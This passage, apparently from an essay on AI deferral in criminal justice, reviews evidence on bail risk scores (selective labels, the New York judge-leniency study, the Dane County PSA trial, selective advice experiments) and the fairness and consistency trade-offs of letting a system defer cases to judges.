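Suppose 100 arrestees have similar records. A judge detains 40 of them because of something she notices at the hearing. She releases the other 60, 9 of whom commit a new crime. The table compares what follows if her suspicions about the 40 were mostly right with what follows if they had no predictive value.

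| | Suspicions mostly right | Suspicions meant nothing |
|---|---|---|
| New crimes by the 60 released (observed) | 9 | 9 |
| New crimes the 40 detained would have committed (never observed) | 32 | 6 |
| Judge's correct decisions | 51 + 32 = 83 | 51 + 6 = 57 |
| Correct decisions if a model released everyone | 51 + 8 = 59 | 51 + 34 = 85 |

The court's records would be identical in both situations. But if the judge's suspicions were right, a deferring system should send these arrestees to her, and if her suspicions were uninformative, it should let the model release them. The comparison rule requires an estimate of the judge's accuracy, and these records are compatible with anything from 51% to 91%. Collecting more cases of the same kind wouldn't narrow that range.

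Researchers sometimes fill in the missing outcomes by assuming that detained people would have behaved like released people with the same recorded features. In the example, this assumes that the judge's suspicions had no predictive value. The model then appears 28 percentage points more accurate than the judge, although it could be 24 points less accurate.

Training only on released defendants doesn't solve the problem either. The model would estimate that people with these records have a 15% risk of committing a new crime, when the true figure could be 41%. The rejector would train only on the judge's decisions to release, so it could never learn where her decisions to detain were correct.

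Even the observed outcomes are imperfect. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi point out that studies usually measure reoffending by new arrests or convictions, which miss many crimes and depend on local police funding. They have more confidence in studies of missed court dates, which courts can record reliably.

### The case that algorithms could beat judges

*Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues, 2017; final version 2018) makes the strongest case that an algorithm could improve bail decisions. It uses data from New York City, where cases were assigned to judges essentially at random and some judges were more lenient than others. This makes it possible to test an algorithm without guessing what every detained person would have done if released.

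Suppose arrestees are assigned at random to a lenient judge or a strict one, so the two groups should be alike. The lenient judge releases 90 of 100 arrestees, and 18 of those 90 miss court. The strict judge releases 80 of 100, and 15 of those 80 miss court. An algorithm can then pick out the 10 riskiest people among the 90 the lenient judge released. If 6 of those 10 missed court, detaining all 10 would have left 80 people free and 12 missed court dates, compared with the strict judge's 15. This comparison uses only observed outcomes.

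Dyevre and Shahvaroughi report that, in the simulations, the algorithm could either reduce crime by up to 24.7% at the same jailing rate or reduce the number of people jailed by up to 41.9% at the same crime rate. It could achieve such gains while also reducing racial disparities.

The study also found that judges released defendants with a predicted risk of 75% nearly as often as those with a risk of 48%. Stricter judges detained additional people from across the whole range of risk, rather than just the next riskiest. Judges also gave too much weight to the current charge, so they were too lenient with high-risk people facing minor charges and too harsh with low-risk people facing serious ones. A model trained to imitate the judges did better than they did, which suggests that part of their error was inconsistency. Kleinberg and colleagues conclude that judges respond to noise as if it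 were signal.

One objection to treating these gains as a forecast is that the comparison between judges works only for defendants whom at least the lenient judges released. For the rest, Kleinberg and colleagues had to run simulations under a range of assumptions about what the judges had noticed. Another objection is that "crime" in these figures mainly means failure to appear in court. A judge who cared more about preventing violence than about missed hearings could look inaccurate by this measure while achieving her own aim. Kleinberg and colleagues reduced this problem by choosing a setting where the law let judges consider only the risk of flight or rearrest. Their results also held up when they allowed for the possibility that judges wanted to spare people with jobs or families.

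A more practical objection is that the simulation has the algorithm make every decision, whereas actual courts give a score to a judge who can ignore it. The algorithm was also a machine-learning model more complex than the scores courts use. The study is therefore good evidence that judges make systematic mistakes, but it doesn't show what happens when a court introduces a score.

Later work on the same data is closer to deferral. According to Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, Rambachan estimated that at least 20% of judges made systematic mistakes in predicting misconduct. Replacing decisions only where such mistakes occurred gave better results than leaving everything to the judges. Whether replacing all decisions improved results depended on how one weighed different errors. This supports premise 1 of the argument for trust by suggesting that a system could identify cases a model would handle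 better, though this work is also a simulation.

### The Dane County trial

The first randomised trial of a risk score in a working court took place in Dane County, Wisconsin. Court staff calculated the PSA for every arrestee but gave the judge a printout only if the case number ended in an even digit. The judge always had a police officer's account of the arrest, and sometimes heard from the defence about the arrestee's job, family and time in the area.

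Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2025), in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, analysed 1,891 first arrests from the trial, about 40% of the cases it enrolled. The judge departed from the PSA's recommendation in just over 30% of cases. Seeing the recommendation raised the judge's agreement with it by 5.6 percentage points (standard error 2.0) but did not make decisions significantly more accurate.

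Randomisation makes this comparison possible despite selective labels. In the analysis, a false negative is an arrestee whom the judge released without bail and who then committed a new crime. A false positive is someone who had to post cash bail but would have committed no new crime if released without it, which nobody can observe. But because chance decided which cases came with a score, the share of arrestees who would commit no new crime if released without bail should be the same in cases with and without one. If the judge correctly releases one percentage point more of all arrestees when she sees the score, she must be imposing unnecessary bail on one point fewer, so the analysis can calculate the change in false positives without knowing their total number.

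The counts that Imai and colleagues published from a slightly earlier version of the data show how this works.

| | No score shown (943 cases) | Score shown (948 cases) | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Released without bail, new crime | 211 (22.4%) | 202 (21.3%) | −1.1 |
| Released without bail, no new crime | 494 (52.4%) | 503 (53.1%) | +0.7 |
| Cash bail | 238 (25.2%) | 243 (25.6%) | +0.4 |

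False negatives fell by 1.1 points. Correct releases rose by 0.7 points, so false positives must have fallen by the same amount. The total error rate was a little under 2 points lower with the score, a difference that could easily arise by chance in groups of this size.

The trial had no group in which decisions followed the score alone, so Ben-Michael and colleagues could only calculate a range for how well the score would have performed by itself. The outcome shows whether the score or the judge was right when the score recommended bail and the judge released the arrestee without it, but not when the score recommended release and the judge imposed bail. For the second kind of disagreement, they considered the best and worst possibilities. The score tended to be harsher than the judge, so most disagreements had an observable outcome and the range was narrow enough to be useful.

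Following the score alone would have led to unnecessary bail substantially more often than the judge's own decisions, while the difference in false negatives was generally not significant. The judge alone was clearly better than the score if an unnecessary bail order counts as at least 1.78 times as bad as releasing someone who commits a new crime. At lower weights, including when the two errors count equally, the evidence was ambiguous. The score was not clearly better at any weight tested, from 0.01 to 100.

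Ben-Michael and colleagues also asked Llama 3, an open language model, to make the decisions using the information that goes into the PSA. It too would have imposed unnecessary bail more often than the judge in every group of arrestees they examined. This is weak evidence about current models, which are much more capable, or about a model that could read the police account as the judge did.

The trial also provides a rare estimate of what deferral could achieve in court, and the gains are very small. Ben-Michael and colleagues looked for the best rule for when to show the judge the PSA, and the best rule for when to follow the PSA instead of the judge, which is a kind of rejector. Both rules used the score only for arrestees with a violence flag and relatively high ratings for missing court and committing new crimes. Showing the score only in these cases would have lowered the error rate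 by about 1 percentage point, and following it only there would have improved the worst-case comparison with the judge by 0.4 points.

The rule for following the score partly reflects the missing outcomes. It overrides the judge only when the score would do better even under the most pessimistic assumptions about those outcomes. If the score recommends releasing someone on whom the judge imposed bail, the most pessimistic assumption is that this person would have committed a crime, so there is hardly ever enough evidence to follow the recommendation. Letting the machine make only decisions in the defendant's favour, as suggested earlier, may be the fairest form of deferral, but it is also the form that court records can least support.

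These are interim results for one judge and one score, and Ben-Michael and colleagues present them as an illustration of their method. Their definition of a correct decision also considers only what an arrestee would do if released without bail. If someone would commit a crime with or without bail, imposing bail counts as correct even though it would not prevent the crime. The trial still weakens the case for premise 3, because the large gains in the New York simulations did not appear when a working court received a simpler score as advice.

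### When advice helps

Advice might do more good if it appeared only when a person needed it. Noti and Chen (2022), in *Learning When to Advise Human Decision Makers*, tested this with 1,096 online participants. Each participant saw 50 defendants and estimated the risk that each one would break the terms of their release before trial. After each estimate, a program used that estimate, an algorithm's estimate and the defendant's details to judge whether advice was likely to help, and showed the algorithm's estimate only if so. Noti and Chen had trained the program on 6,250 estimates from an earlier experiment.

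The program gave advice on 37% of estimates. It was right 74.1% of the time about whether the algorithm's estimate was more accurate than the participant's. The score in the table is 1 minus the average distance between the estimate and the outcome, so higher is better.

| | No advice | Advice every time | Advice when likely to help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average score | 0.560 | 0.578 | 0.622 |
| False positive rate | 52.6% | 38.0% | 22.9% |
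| False negative rate | 36.3% | 41.8% | 51.4% |

Selective advice produced the most accurate estimates of the three, and by this score participants did slightly better than the algorithm. The algorithm remained ahead by another score, which penalises large errors more heavily. Much of the difference came from lower estimates of risk. Participants with selective advice wrongly rated far fewer people as high risk, but missed more than half of those who later broke their terms. A court concerned mainly with missed violations might not consider this an improvement.

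Constant advice also made people imitate the algorithm. The algorithm never estimated zero risk, and participants who always saw its estimates almost never did either. Participants without advice chose zero 10.5% of the time and were more accurate than usual when they did. Those with selective advice were also more accurate when they chose zero. People responded more strongly to advice when it was rare, even if its timing was random, much as confident users did in the experiment by Wolczynski and colleagues.

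All the defendants in this experiment had been free before trial, so Noti and Chen knew what each had done, but the results don't cover people whom judges would detain. The participants were not judges, and the algorithm did the task better than they did. In Dane County, where the judge had more information and the score was harsher, choosing when to give advice barely helped because the advice had little to add.

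Judges' use of scores can also change over time. Virginia introduced a risk score in 2003 to help judges divert low-risk offenders from prison. According to Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, Stevenson and Doleac found that judges often departed from its recommendations and that its influence declined over the years, the opposite of growing automation bias. In a simulation, following every recommendation would have shortened sentences and reduced imprisonment but slightly increased reoffending. This result is tentative because of selective labels. Stevenson and Doleac assumed that imprisoned people would have reoffended as often as released people with the same score.

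Some judges override algorithms better than others. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi describe a study by Angelova and colleagues of 62 bail judges, a minority of whom did better than the algorithm's recommendations. The better judges seemed to use relevant details, such as aggravating circumstances. The others were more likely to jail people with an out-of-state address, which predicted little. A system that treated all judges alike when deferring would therefore send some defendants to judges less accurate than the algorithm. But building a rejector that used each judge's record would require a court to rank its own judges, using records in which many outcomes are missing.

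### When deferral treats groups unequally

Dividing defendants between two procedures, as a deferring system does, can be unfair even if every decision is correct. Suppose a court's system immediately releases people it predicts with high confidence to be safe, and the others wait in jail overnight for a judge. If it defers 20% of long-term residents but 50% of recent arrivals, whose records are in another state, recent arrivals are two and a half times as likely to spend a night in jail, even if the judge then treats everyone alike. Whether deferral is a burden or a benefit depends on what each procedure offers. If the system could also order detention, the people it didn't defer might be worse off, because they would not get a hearing before a judge.

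A score that performs equally well for two groups by common standards can still lead to unequal waiting. Suppose that 400 of 1,000 people in group A and 200 of 1,000 in group B would reoffend if released, and the system sends 400 people from A and 200 from B to a judge. In both groups, 60% of the people it sends would reoffend, and they make up 60% of the group's reoffenders. But among people who would not reoffend, 160 of 600 in A (27%) have to wait, compared with 80 of 800 in B (10%).

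This conflict is mathematical because, as Dyevre and Shahvaroughi explain, a score generally can't satisfy every definition of fairness when groups reoffend at different rates. A similar conflict underlies the dispute over COMPAS. The Wisconsin Supreme Court cites an analysis of Florida data that found Black defendants were far more likely than white defendants to receive a wrongly high rating, but COMPAS's developer disputed that conclusion.

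Abstention can also widen the gap in errors between groups. Suppose a model was trained on fewer people from group B and is overconfident about them. It defers 200 of 1,000 cases in each group, and a judge gets 30 of each 200 wrong.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Model's errors if it decides everything | 100 | 200 |
| Model's errors on the 800 cases it keeps | 30 | 150 |
| Judge's errors on the 200 deferred cases | 30 | 30 |
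| Total errors with deferral | 60 | 180 |

Both groups gain from deferral, but A gains much more. People in B were twice as likely as people in A to receive a wrong decision before deferral, and are three times as likely afterwards. Deferring the same share of each group doesn't prevent this, because the model is confident but wrong in many of B's cases.

The court could reduce the gap by deferring more people from B, but those people would wait longer. Unequal deferral can also be a deliberate remedy, as in Madras and colleagues' simulations with a biased expert. But if real judges are harsher towards B, sending them more of its members could make matters worse. Deferring to human discretion is not neutral, since Stevenson and Doleac found that departures from the score in Virginia were associated with longer sentences for Black defendants.

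Involving a person doesn't automatically remove an algorithm's disparities. Noti and Chen measured how much more harshly each group of participants treated Black defendants than white ones, with zero meaning no difference. The figure was 0.094 without advice, 0.152 with constant advice and 0.145 with selective advice. The algorithm alone had the largest disparity. Selective advice therefore passed on part of the algorithm's disparity, although it made estimates more accurate.

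In Dane County, Imai and colleagues found no substantial effect of the PSA on racial differences in the judge's decisions. They found suggestive evidence that it made the judge more lenient with women and stricter with men it rated as risky, although gender is not one of its inputs. A court that adopted deferral would have to examine waiting times, outcomes and errors for each group.

### Individual judgment and consistency

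A defendant can reasonably expect a decision that responds to his own circumstances and the same treatment as others in his position. The *Loomis* decision gives priority to individual judgment. The case for consistency starts from how much outcomes depend on the judge. Sendhil Mullainathan and his co-authors describe a system in which judges differ widely in how they treat the same type of defendant, and each judge's decisions vary from day to day.

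Manchanda and colleagues measured how consistently magistrates decide bail, using 22,361 decisions by 21 magistrates in Harris County. The same magistrate reached the same outcome on similar cases 76% of the time, but different magistrates did so only about 55% of the time. The cases were similar in the court's data, so facts missing from the data may justify some of the differences. But missing facts should affect both comparisons, so they can't easily explain why magistrates agreed with themselves so much more often. For one pair of magistrates, models of their decisions predicted different outcomes in 94% of cases involving defendants aged 24 or younger.

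After Manchanda and colleagues removed the 18% of cases that no good model of the magistrate could predict, small decision trees could reproduce at least 85% of the remaining decisions of 17 of the 21 magistrates. Removing those cases makes the magistrates look more rule-bound than they are. Manchanda and colleagues then read the records of 100 of the removed cases, all of which involved mistakes on forms, information from outside the county, or details missing from the data. In two family assault cases with similar recorded features, for example, the magistrate released one defendant without cash bail but not the other, because one attack had been much more severe.

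These findings suggest that a consistent rule could handle ordinary cases, where the outcome now depends too much on which magistrate hears the case, while judges concentrate on cases with unusual facts. But a rejector can't use facts that are missing from the data, so it would apply the ordinary rule to severe and mild assaults alike.

The value of consistency also depends on the rule being applied. In Dane County, judges who always followed the PSA would have treated people with the same ratings alike, but they would have imposed unnecessary bail on more of them. A court can also make its judges more consistent without handing any cases to a machine. Manchanda and colleagues, who do not advocate replacing judges, suggest training and shared guidelines based on where magistrates disagree.

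If a court let a system decide some cases, it could give every defendant the right to have a judge decide instead. Defendants and their lawyers often know facts that are missing from the data, so they could correct some of the rejector's mistakes. This would work less well for defendants with poor legal help, and for facts that only the prosecution or the victim knows. The prosecution would need a similar right, and if both sides used it often, judges would again hear most cases.
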